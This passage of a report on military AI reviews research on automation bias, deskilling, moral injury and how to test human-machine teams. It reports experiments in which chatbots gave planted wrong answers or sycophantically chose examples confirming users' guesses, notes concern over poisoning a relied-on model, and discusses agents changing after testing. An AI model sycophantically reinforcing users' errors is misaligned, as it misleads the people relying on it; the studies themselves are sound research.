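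Most of the known uses are office work. Officials have boasted of using the portal to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Staff have also created 100,000 agents with the portal. Some of the work is closer to the fighting force. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that streamlines workflows for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps.

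*AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, covers 131 officer specialties and estimates that existing tools could heavily affect as much as 64% of the daily workload in some of them. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, sees little sign of a revolution in the work of the Pentagon's action officers, who prepare papers and guide them through approval. Both accounts could be accurate, since an officer may use a chatbot every day to tidy emails while the procedure for approving a paper stays the same.

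The Pentagon may not know how AI tools affect the people who use them. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring these effects or taking steps to keep users mentally sharp. A former senior official who had worked on AI in combat suggested that the rush to deploy the models might explain this.

### Adopting the chatbot's answer

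Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which the person keeps thinking about the problem. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people.

All participants tried seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but the tempting answer is 10. Participants could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o, which had secret instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others, with a short explanation either way.

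In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot opened it for about half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The table shows the share of puzzles people solved in two of the experiments.

| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no reward | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
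| Third, with reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer on their own. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% understates it, because it includes puzzles people answered without opening the chatbot. If those who opened it would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, their success rate must have dropped from about 46% to about 19% when the chatbot was wrong. They would then have lost nearly six in ten of the right answers they would have reached alone.

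The West Point cadets gave up only about one in ten, and the Australian cadets hardly responded to labels, probably because both groups could check the advice with their own eyes. The West Point cadets also had to answer before they saw the advice. Staff officers with a chatbot usually ask it first, as Shaw and Nave's participants could, so Shaw and Nave's result may be a better guide to office work than the cadet experiments.

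This is not a reason to avoid chatbots, however. If this one had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have solved about 67% of the puzzles, whereas copying every answer would have let them solve 90%. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. But a person who defers gives up the chance to notice when the system fails, and people in this study were poor at noticing. Those with access to the chatbot were more confident than those without it (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

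The experiments do not establish that users relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, although Defense One reports that they did. In the third experiment, people were as confident after wrong advice as after right advice, which suggests that they had not noticed the errors.

That experiment also tested a remedy, giving some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and telling them at once whether they had been right. They overruled 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for the others, and followed slightly more of the right advice. Even with money and feedback, people did almost 19 points worse with wrong advice than with none. Instructors could copy this remedy in training, where they know the answers. Staff work seldom offers such quick feedback, because an officer who sends an estimate to a higher headquarters may never learn whether it was correct.

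Soldiers might follow wrong advice less often than these students and online volunteers did. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow it, and armies select officers partly for such ability. But each session was short, so the experiments show only how people behave while a chatbot is available, not that using one makes them worse thinkers.

### How a chatbot can confirm a wrong idea

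A chatbot can also mislead without making a false statement. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as even numbers that rise by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another example from an AI agent based on GPT-5.1. The researchers varied the agent's instructions.

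| How the agent chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| As it liked, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

Another version had instructions to praise participants' thinking, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. Users of the ordinary chatbot did no better, so the choice of examples seems to have made the rule harder to find even without compliments.

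Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that this can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose someone thinks two rules are equally likely. The narrow rule allows ten sets of numbers, and the broad rule allows 1,000, including those ten. The person then sees one of the ten, picked at random from the sets the true rule allows. That set had a 1 in 10 chance of being picked under the narrow rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the broad one. The probability that the narrow rule is true is now 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.001), or about 99%.

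After a person names the narrow rule, the chatbot will pick one of the ten examples whichever rule is true. Its example is therefore not evidence for either rule, and the odds should stay even. A person who assumes the example was chosen at random will still become almost certain of the narrow rule.

The military equivalent is an intelligence officer who suspects that a brigade is about to attack and asks a chatbot for signs of it. The chatbot may find accurate reports of fuel deliveries and road repairs but leave out reports of soldiers going on leave. Analysts learn to compare rival explanations, which should give them some protection. The experiment had low stakes, took the typical participant five and a half minutes, and used a puzzle in which examples that fit the narrow guess could never show it was wrong. The officer, by contrast, would eventually find out about the mistake if the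 brigade never attacked.

People found the rule about half as often when they were given contradictory examples as when they were given random ones. A staff that tells its chatbot to play devil's advocate may therefore gain less than one that asks for a fair sample of all the reports. This would be easy to test with trainee analysts.

### When everyone reasons alike

According to Defense One, a 2026 paper from the Air Force Research Laboratory argues that language models make people's writing and reasoning more uniform by reinforcing dominant styles. The paper, which University of Southern California computer scientist Morteza Dehghani co-wrote, draws together earlier research. Defense One gives no measurements from it, so the size of the effect is unclear.

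Dehghani sees two dangers for armed forces. One is that machine-polished text removes clues about the writer. A commander may know, for example, that one captain always expects the worst, or may infer from a clipped, untidy report that a unit is under fire. If officers run their drafts through the same chatbot, their reports all arrive in the same calm prose.

The other danger is to how analysts reason. Dehghani says the models tend towards an orderly, step-by-step style and could discourage experienced analysts from the intuitive leaps that identify rare exceptions. This is plausible, but written steps also let a colleague find the weak one. A gut feeling is harder to question and can be wrong, as it was when the crew of the Vincennes misjudged the aircraft on their screens. Losing intuition would matter most when a veteran notices that something is wrong before being able to explain why.

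Armies already teach standard formats for orders and reports so that a tired reader can find the grid reference in the usual place. AI may therefore change military prose less than civilian writing. The formats do less to keep AI from making the content more alike. Two officers can fill in the same form with different ideas about the enemy, but they are less likely to if they both ask the same model.

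### When the software is switched off

To find out whether a skill has faded, researchers have to watch people work without the machine. Shaw and Nave cite a study of doctors by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) that did this. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers looked at 1,443 examinations that experienced doctors carried out without the software, and compared those from the three months before it arrived with those from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

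The patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain some of the difference. The reason for any real decline is also uncertain. Doctors used to seeing a box around each growth may search less carefully when no box appears, in which case they could recover within days, or they may have lost the ability to recognise growths and need retraining. Following the same doctors for several weeks without the software would help distinguish these explanations.

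This result probably applies to military work better than the puzzle experiments do. Imagery analysts do a very similar job, searching pictures for rare objects while software marks the likely ones. If they find a fifth fewer objects when the software is off, as the doctors did, their unit will discover the problem when an enemy has cut the network.

Pilots have long used automation. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument.

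The researchers had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they could not measure a decline, and the autopilots were not AI. Still, if thinking skills fade sooner than physical ones, a staff officer's ability to estimate a march time is at greater risk than an infantry soldier's ability to clear a jammed rifle. No public study seems to have measured soldiers' skills before they began using AI and again after long use, with the AI switched off.

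### From recruit to commander

The studies of doctors and pilots concern people who learned their job before a machine took over part of it, whereas a recruit may never learn that part. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) followed nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils in Turkey through maths lessons. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than pupils without one, but 17% lower in a later exam that everyone took unaided. A version designed to give hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the harm, but its users did no better in the exam than pupils who had practised without a chatbot.

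Some AI tutors do speed up learning. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) found that Harvard physics students learned more in less time from a purpose-built AI tutor than in class. Both results probably apply to much basic military training, because recruits also learn set procedures with known answers. Whether a junior soldier gains or loses skill depends on whether the tool teaches the task or does it. GHOSTCREW, which recommends actions to junior red-team operators at Army Cyber Command, is closer to a tool that gives answers. It may help novices do useful work from the first day without developing their own skill, even after two years.

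The loss of a skill would affect an army slowly. SCSP points out that a soldier who enlists today will still be serving in 2045. Armies promote their sergeants and colonels from within and can hardly hire experienced ones from outside, so a skill that recruits stop learning now will be missing from the senior ranks in about 20 years.

Small Wars Journal describes one way to teach soldiers early on to doubt AI. Army instructors use Athena, a grading assistant that soldiers developed, and practise questioning the grades it recommends. The aim is for people to do this hundreds of times before anyone has to question a targeting recommendation under fire. Grading is a good place to practise because a wrong grade does little harm. But the instructors already know the subject they are marking, and a junior soldier who has learned only to be suspicious of software will not know which of its answers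 to reject.

For a staff officer, the change is from writing plans to editing them. Editing is quicker, and the benefit can be large when time is short. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people given 30 seconds per puzzle solved 33% of them unaided. Those who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. A hurried staff therefore has the most to gain from a reliable tool, but little capacity to compensate when the tool fails.

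In the longer term, an officer who edits plans instead of writing them learns less about the operation. People remember material they have produced better than material they have read, which psychologists call the generation effect. An officer who has worked out the fuel plan will probably remember on the third day which battalion has no fuel to spare. Editing also keeps the officer close to the first draft, as the anchoring in the War College wargame showed. Writing every tenth plan by hand would maintain the skill with modest extra work, provided that somebody senior makes sure officers have time for it.

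Software that saves the writer time does not always save the headquarters time. Suppose a report takes four hours to write and ten people each spend half an hour reading it, for a total of nine hours. If a chatbot cuts the writing to one hour, the total falls to six. But if the staff then sends twice as many reports because they are so easy to write, the total rises to 12, and the headquarters would have less attention left for judgement than it had before the chatbot.

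Commanders face a difficulty in that all their options may come from one model. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that deferring to software erodes a commander's ability to grasp a whole situation at a glance, which the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil* and which they say develops through practice. They also argue that shared models reduce the variety of thinking that lets people see what the models miss. They present no data to support these claims.

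Staffs that rely on the same AI model may all overlook the same threat. For example, if three staffs each have a 20% chance of overlooking a threat and think independently, all three will overlook it less than 1% of the time. If they all take their ideas from one model and share its blind spots, that figure rises to 20%, even though no staff has become worse at its job, because the commander is effectively getting one opinion instead of three.

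GenAI.mil offers models from three companies, which should help, though models trained on much the same text may also make some of the same mistakes. In March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, raised another concern about dependence when he said that a rogue developer could poison a model that users had come to rely on.

Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* proposes using deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, in place of purely generative models. Such software is easier to test, but it would not make plans more varied, because every staff that entered the same facts would receive the same plan.

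Today's generals formed their judgement before these tools existed. They can compare a chatbot's plan with 30 years of experience, so they may well gain more in attention than they lose. A trial with current commanders would therefore be weak evidence of how AI affects a colonel in 2045 who has used it since basic training.

### Moral skill and moral injury

The philosopher Shannon Vallor applied the idea of deskilling to ethics in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) and *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Following Aristotle, Vallor holds that people acquire moral judgement by practice. A lieutenant learns when to hold fire at a checkpoint by facing such decisions, living with the results and hearing from more experienced soldiers. If machines make or frame these decisions, fewer soldiers will get the practice. Vallor also allows for upskilling, since technology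 could give people more practice, for example by simulating a difficult checkpoint.

This prediction is reasonable by analogy with other skills, but nobody seems to have tracked soldiers' moral judgement over years of working with AI. Measuring it would be difficult because two experienced officers can disagree about whether a lieutenant should have fired, whereas a pilot either recognises a failed instrument or does not. The prediction also depends on the assumption that war teaches good ethics. Some soldiers learn restraint from combat, but others learn contempt for the people around them.

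Moral injury is lasting distress from taking part in or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs. Campbell (2026), in *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield*, reports that chaplains with the US Army in Europe and Africa had begun preparing for it. Their training covered the detachment that people can feel when flying attack drones through a video headset, and how automated systems may leave less time to think about consequences.

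Jesse Kirkpatrick, who studies military ethics at George Mason University, told Campbell that moral injury could arise from "nominal responsibility without genuine control". This describes the position of an officer who approves a recommendation, learns later that it killed a family and cannot honestly say what other options the screen would have allowed. Kirkpatrick also described how drone operators can come to feel close to the people they watch from a distance. An operator might watch someone plant a bomb in the morning and teach children football in the evening, and then take part in killing that person.

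Both cases are hypothetical. Kirkpatrick cautioned that it is not yet known whether AI increases moral injury. AI could reduce it if better target identification means that fewer soldiers kill the wrong people.

If Vallor's prediction is right, moral injury will be harder to measure. Moral injury requires someone to feel that an act was wrong, and a soldier whose moral judgement never developed may feel nothing. If reported injury falls after AI arrives, soldiers may be doing less harm or noticing it less, and researchers could not tell which from a survey of distress alone.

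### Drawing a competence line

In *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, Reid (2026) proposes that the US Army decide deliberately which skills to keep. Reid's "competence line" sorts tasks into those that should move to machines, those that people and machines should do together, and those soldiers must still be able to do without a machine. Commanders would draw the line for their own soldiers, then train and assess them against it.

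The proposal addresses a real problem, since without a decision each skill fades when people stop using it. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* draws a related lesson from the early M16 rifle, which the Army issued with no cleaning kits and little training, and which jammed in firefights. The article argues that leaders must know the weaknesses of new equipment and what to do when it fails.

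The line is hard to draw because the categories overlap. Suppose software calculates how long a column will take to reach a river and an officer checks the result. The task is shared, but the officer will spot an impossible speed only by knowing how fast loaded trucks move on a bad road, and most officers learned that by doing the calculation themselves. Many shared tasks therefore also belong on the list of unaided skills, at least during training.

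The list then grows, but time for practice is limited. If a battalion can spare 200 hours a year for unaided work and each skill takes ten hours to maintain, it can keep 20 skills. It could sensibly choose them by weighing how likely the machine is to fail when the skill is needed, how much harm the failure would do, and how long people would take to relearn the skill. There is more reason to practise requesting artillery fire, which cannot wait until the network returns, than writing a report to Congress, which usually can.

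Letting commanders choose which skills their soldiers keep practising has drawbacks. Commanders know their unit's mission, but soldiers change units every few years, and a sergeant may arrive without a skill that the previous commander thought unnecessary. A commander who drops a skill also gains training hours at once, while a successor deals with the consequences. An army-wide list of minimum skills would reduce both problems, though it would be slow to change as the machines improved.

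Reid wants human judgement as a safeguard against flawed output, but this reason weakens as the output improves. Scharre argued that some decisions need a person for ethical reasons, however good the software is. If he is right, Vallor's reasoning implies that people will have to practise making those decisions.

Wrongly dropping a skill is harder to correct than wrongly keeping one, because an army can stop teaching a skill in a day but may need years to rebuild it. The US Naval Academy dropped lessons in navigating by the stars in the era of satellite navigation, then brought them back in 2015, partly because of fears that an enemy could disrupt the satellites. Civilian sailors and old textbooks had preserved that skill. But nobody outside the armed forces practises coordinating artillery with an infantry attack, so an army that lets such a skill lapse may have no one left to teach it.

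## How a human-machine team could be validated before and after fielding

Validation means showing that something does its intended job in the conditions where people will use it. In a human-machine team, a person does part of that job. An army has to check that people and software work better together than either does alone, and that soldiers have kept the skills it decided they need. Most tests of military AI score only the software, so they cannot show whether the team works better.

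### Why a score for the machine is not enough

*Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) describes two hypothetical systems. One has an algorithm that is right 95% of the time, but its users struggle to correct its errors. The other's algorithm is right 90% of the time, but the system works better with people and may be more reliable in use.

Invented figures for 1,000 yes-or-no decisions show how officers could do better with a less accurate system. With a system that is 95% accurate, they catch 5 of its 50 errors and wrongly reject 38 correct answers, so 917 decisions are right. With one that is 90% accurate, they catch 70 of its 100 errors and wrongly reject 9 correct answers, so 961 are right. A force that tested only the algorithms would buy the 95% system and get more wrong decisions.

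Helmer and colleagues add that many designs rely on a person to correct the machine's errors, but testers seldom check whether people do so. Testers also tend to overlook the chance that a person will overrule the machine when it is correct. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) likewise warns that technical measures may not reflect operational performance.

The Boeing 737 MAX is an extreme civilian case. HQDA G-1 & JSOU summarise a study by Lieutenant Colonel Shannon Beers of the aircraft's MCAS software, which pushed the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing left the software out of the flight manuals. When the sensor gave false readings, pilots faced commands and warnings they had not been trained to understand, and 346 people died in two crashes. Tests by engineers who knew about the software could not have shown how pilots unaware of it would respond.

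How a team divides its work between people and machines also affects its results. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) simulated a ground vehicle crossing a minefield while a drone scanned the roads ahead. They varied who judged whether a road was clear, who chose the route and who could overrule whom, but kept the technical performance the same. The teams' results changed significantly and did not simply fall between the person-only and AI-only baselines. Enlarging the map, with the same density of mines, greatly changed how some arrangements compared with the others.

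This simulation used rules to represent people. One rule, for example, raised the confidence the simulated person required of the AI by 20% after the vehicle hit a mine. The simulation therefore cannot show what soldiers would do, but it is good reason to test a team again if the force moves an approval step or sends the team to different terrain.

### Three scores on the same cases

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes asking whether a team can do what neither the human nor the AI could do alone, or can do a task significantly better than either. To answer that, evaluators need to score the person alone, the machine alone, and both together on the same cases. The Air Force's DASH trials produced public scores for software and for crews, but none for the quality of the plans the two made together.

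To test target identification, testers could collect 200 archived cases in which later evidence settled whether a vehicle was hostile. Each officer would judge 100 cases alone and the other 100 with the software, so nobody would see a case twice. Half the officers would get the two sets the other way round, so that each case is judged both with and without the software. The software would also judge all 200 cases by itself. Officers would have the same sources and time limit in both conditions. Half of them would start with the software, so that testers do not mistake the benefit of practice for a benefit of the software.

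The test cases must also resemble the team's actual work. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) recommends field observation and interviews to establish who the users are, how they divide the work and what range of situations they meet. Tests on clear daytime photographs, for example, would reveal little about how well a night shift works with poor ones.

The test could give results like these, which are invented:

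| Condition | Officer alone | Machine alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 82% | 90% | 88% |
| Cases with decoys | 76% | 63% | 70% |
| Ordinary cases, after six months' use and with the software off | 74% | n/a | n/a |

The software raises the officer's score by six points on ordinary cases and lowers it by six points on cases with decoys. Judged by accuracy alone, it is worth having if decoys affect fewer than half of the decisions.

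The same figures can help a force decide whether to keep the officer in the decision. Compared with the machine alone, keeping the officer lowers accuracy by two points on ordinary cases and raises it by seven when there are decoys, so it improves overall accuracy once decoys affect more than about 22% of decisions. A force may have legal or moral reasons to keep the officer even if decoys are rarer than that, but it would then know how much accuracy it was giving up.

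The bottom row shows a loss that testers could detect only with the software switched off. Officers who scored 82% before the software arrived score 74% without it six months later. To attribute that fall to the software, testers would need to compare these officers with a similar group who had worked without it for the same six months, because skills fade for other reasons too. HQDA G-1 & JSOU also summarise an Air Force thesis by Michael Brode, which recommends training operators both with and without automation. Testing operators under both conditions would show whether the training had worked.

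A team can be useful without outperforming both the officer and the machine working alone. A commander short of staff, for example, may well want a team that matches the officer's accuracy in a tenth of the time.

### What to measure

Developers could not tell from accuracy alone what to repair. A team can score badly because people follow wrong advice, ignore right advice, or are too busy to read any of it.

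| Measure | How testers could obtain it |
|---|---|
| Joint accuracy | Score final decisions, giving more weight to the worst mistakes |
| Acceptance of right advice | Count correct recommendations that officers adopt, and compare with their unaided score on the same cases |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Count wrong recommendations that officers adopt, and compare with how often officers make the same mistake alone |
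| Omission errors | Include threats for which the software raises no alert |
| Time | Run the clock from the arrival of information to a checked decision |
| Workload | Take ratings and give a small side task, on quiet shifts and during a surge |
| Situation awareness | Pause the exercise, blank the screens and ask what is happening and what will happen next |
| Performance without the machine | Switch the software off without warning |
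| Performance when the machine is deceived | Add decoys or false reports |

If testers ask officers for their own answer before showing them the machine's, they can tell whether an error came from deference or an independent mistake, but the question also makes officers think harder than they would at work. Testers could ask it in a random half of the cases and compare the results with the other half to measure how much it changes them.

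Situation awareness takes the most work to measure, because somebody has to write questions for each scenario and interrupt the exercise to ask them. Self-rating questionnaires take less work but can mislead, because people who have lost track of a battle may not know it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for measures beyond self-report, but tells testers to promise them only if they will have the resources.

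### How many wrong recommendations a test needs

Imagine that an army has two training courses and wants to know whether one of them makes officers less likely to follow wrong advice. It would like to be able to tell a rate of 18% from a rate of 8%, roughly the gap between civilians and West Point cadets. The usual formula for the number of trials in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

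Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.18 and 0.08. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 10 percentage points. The formula gives about 174 trials per group.

The 174 trials in each group must all be ones in which the software is wrong. If it is wrong 3% of the time, each group of officers would have to make about 5,800 decisions to encounter that many errors. More accurate software would require even more decisions, 17,400 at an error rate of 1%, so in practice testers have to plant errors.

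The formula also assumes that trials are independent, as if each came from a different person. An officer who trusts the machine may accept several of ten wrong recommendations, so those ten trials carry less information than one trial from each of ten officers. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number of trials by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of trials per person and r measures how alike one person's responses are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). The table assumes r = 0.1.

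| Wrong recommendations each officer sees | Trials needed per group | Officers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 | 174 |
| 5 | 244 | 49 |
| 10 | 331 | 34 |
| 20 | 505 | 26 |

Helmer and colleagues warn that most tests can recruit tens of participants at best, so two groups of 34 would be just about feasible. If each decision took five minutes and the software made only its natural 3% of errors, each officer would need about 28 hours to encounter ten errors. Planting errors in a tenth of the cases would cut that to a little over eight hours.

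A test of a few hundred decisions cannot rule out rare disasters. If a team makes 300 decisions and never approves a strike on a hospital, the true rate of such strikes could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 decisions without one. For errors that a force cannot tolerate at all, a fixed rule in the software, such as a block on strikes against listed hospitals, is a better safeguard than a good test score, provided the list is current.

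### When testers plant the errors

Planted errors change the behaviour that the test is supposed to measure. People check more when a machine fails often, so a test with errors in a tenth of the cases will probably make officers look more careful than they would be with a machine that errs 3% of the time. Suppose they follow 8% of wrong advice in the test and 18% in service. Over 10,000 recommendations containing 300 errors, the army would expect from the test that officers would follow 24 of the errors, but they would follow 54.

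Knowing about the planted errors has a similar effect, because an officer who has heard that the test contains them will look for them. The planted errors may also differ from the machine's own mistakes. Testers tend to invent errors they can describe, such as a bus labelled as a tank, whereas a real classifier may fail on a patch of shadow that no person would think of.

Testers can reduce these problems but not remove them. They can reuse mistakes that the software has actually made. They can plant errors at two or three rates in different groups and see how quickly vigilance falls as errors become rarer. They can also hide a few errors in weeks of routine exercises instead of concentrating them in one day.

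The most valuable trial is the machine's first error after a long run of correct answers, because complacency should do the most damage then. Each officer can provide only one such trial. Based on the figures in the table, comparing two groups on this measure alone would take 348 officers. That is too many for most programmes, but an army that already runs large exercises could do it by adding one false recommendation per participant.

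Planting errors is riskier in live operations than in exercises. Software on airport X-ray machines sometimes adds a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag, then displays a message saying it was a test. This is safe because the worst outcome is a delay. A false target in a strike queue could kill people if the system failed to withdraw it, so forces should confine the method to exercises and to work that leads to no immediate action, such as sorting imagery.

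### What American rules ask for

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational tests of AI, which take place under realistic conditions. Every programme's test strategy must include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. Testers must assess whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. They must also keep a set of test data that developers never see and that allows for erroneous inputs.

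This covers much of what a good test needs. But the manual's list of human-machine measures does not include a comparison with the person or the machine working alone, so a programme could comply without finding out whether its team was better than either. The manual also excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, so it provides no procedure for the language models inside Maven or GenAI.mil. Far more people now use these models than used any such model when the manual came out.

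The guidebook, which programmes are not required to follow, covers tests during development. It lists 13 aspects of how people work with a system, including trust, workload and users' knowledge of its limits, and gives an action for each. It says testers should judge the quality of training on representative troops, "not engineers, contractors, or 'golden' crews". By that standard, the two commanders of DARPA's OFFSET swarm were unsuitable test subjects because they had spent four years developing it. According to the guidebook, nobody has ready-made measures for the effect of a system's explanations or for unexpected behaviour that arises when several systems interact.

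The Institute for Defense Analyses (2021), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, gave the Pentagon's operational test office a framework of measures for human-machine teams. But since then there have been too few people to apply such measures.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. DefenseScoop reported that it previously had 82 civilians and 12 military staff, while CBS News reported 118 civilians. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and said redundant work was slowing weapons delivery.

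A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. Work on a support contract also stopped, which disrupted access to test data for about two months.

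The cuts weakened the outside check on operational testing, though the services' own agencies still run the tests. The cuts may affect AI more than other weapons, because this office wrote the AI manual and approves exceptions to it for the programmes it oversees. The same, smaller staff will presumably also have to write the missing rules for generative AI.

### Agents that change after the test

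In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 testing practices to see whether testing and oversight of this kind are feasible.

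The case for trusting a system consists of a claim, evidence and an argument that connects the two. For example, the claim might be that an agent will report an enemy build-up within an hour, and the evidence might be that it did so in 190 of 200 simulations. The argument has to establish that the simulations resemble the theatre where the agent will work, and that the agent will not have changed since it was tested.

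Agents undermine that argument because they choose their own sources and tools, pass work to other agents, and keep a memory. An agent tested in March may behave differently in June because of what it has stored since, even if nobody has updated it. Richard and colleagues conclude that the available methods cannot support broad claims about how a whole system will behave. Narrower claims remain possible, for example about a fixed mission, limits that the software enforces while it runs, or the amount of variation between runs.

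Richard and colleagues leave open whether people can supervise these systems, partly because answering that requires experiments with people and partly because operators can learn how far to rely on an agent only if its performance is stable. Unstable performance also affects the three-way comparison of human, machine and team. If the machine's score changes from week to week, the team's score is valid only for a while. They suggest setting conditions under which test evidence stops being valid and making a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. This would at least stop a force from citing a two-year-old test of an agent that has kept learning since.

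### NATO and allied practice

NATO has produced more research than rules on this subject. A group under its Human Factors and Medicine Panel published a report in January 2026 on meaningful human control over military AI, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. *Team Metrics* (2024), a Dutch paper for a NATO meeting, calls for measuring coordination and readiness across the whole group when several people control several drones together. Such measures could catch failures that individual scores would miss, such as when two competent operators each assume the other is watching a third drone.

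Helmer and colleagues' paper came out of a session with speakers from the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore. Michael Boardman, of the British defence ministry's science laboratory, argued that testers must treat the user's training and understanding as part of the system. When a system's setting or use changes, they should test it again, perhaps quickly and in the theatre of war. Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth of the Australian Army wanted rules based on outcomes, because lists of required inputs don't suit AI well.

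These are principles, and the speakers presented no scores for actual teams. The audience also disagreed about what human-centred testing is. More people rejected than accepted the statement that such testing measures human performance with AI-enabled systems, although only about a fifth of those present worked mainly in testing.

### The supplier's doubt

In March 2026 an official at Anthropic, whose Claude model was then used in Maven, told Defense One that the company's chief worry was that it had not validated that the model could reliably compile target lists. Anthropic also had no way of knowing how the military was using its tools, and learned only afterwards that the military had used them to help plan the American raid into Venezuela on 3 January.

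That concern differs from Anthropic's better-known objection to autonomous weapons. In a lawsuit against the government that month, quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Sues Trump Pentagon Over 'Supply Chain Risk' Designation*, the company said it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and lacked confidence that it would work reliably there. It had earlier refused to allow Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons because of unreliability. That refusal doesn't cover a target list that officers approve, but evidence is still needed that the list is sound and that officers can find its errors.

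The company was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, so it had a reason to stress its product's limits, although doing so rarely wins a supplier customers. The official's remark does not show that Claude compiled bad lists or that nobody had tested it. The military may have run its own tests and kept the results secret.

Neither the supplier nor the military could easily validate the team alone. The supplier knows how it trained the model but has no access to the classified networks, the real targets or the officers. Scientific American points out that the supplier might be unable to say where analysis ends and targeting begins. The military has the targets and the officers but must work out the model's weaknesses from outside. A former senior military official told Defense One that this was "almost becoming a journey of discovery for the government", and guessed that suppliers had one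 or two people on site at most. Contracts could require both sides to test the team together before its first operational use and share what they find.

### Watching the team after fielding

Even a thorough test shows only how a team performs at the time of the test. The guidebook warns that a machine's performance can drift as its surroundings change, and that people often become less engaged as machines take over tasks, so it recommends evaluating both after fielding.

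Logging every recommendation and response is the simplest way to notice a change. If a staff used to consider each recommendation for six minutes and refuse 8% of them, and now takes 40 seconds and refuses 1%, either the software has improved or the staff have stopped checking. To find out which, reviewers who have not seen the software's answers must examine a random sample of the same cases. Detecting a rise in the software's error rate from 3% to 6% takes about 750 cases from before the change and 750 from after it, at the 5% significance level and 80% power used earlier.

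Updates need special attention because a more accurate machine can make the team perform worse. For example, if software gets 900 of 1,000 images right and makes all its mistakes at night, its users may learn to check it after dark and catch 90 of the 100 errors. If an update then cuts the errors to 60 but scatters them across day and night, users may catch only six. The machine's accuracy would rise from 90% to 94%, but the number of errors users miss would rise from 10 to 54.

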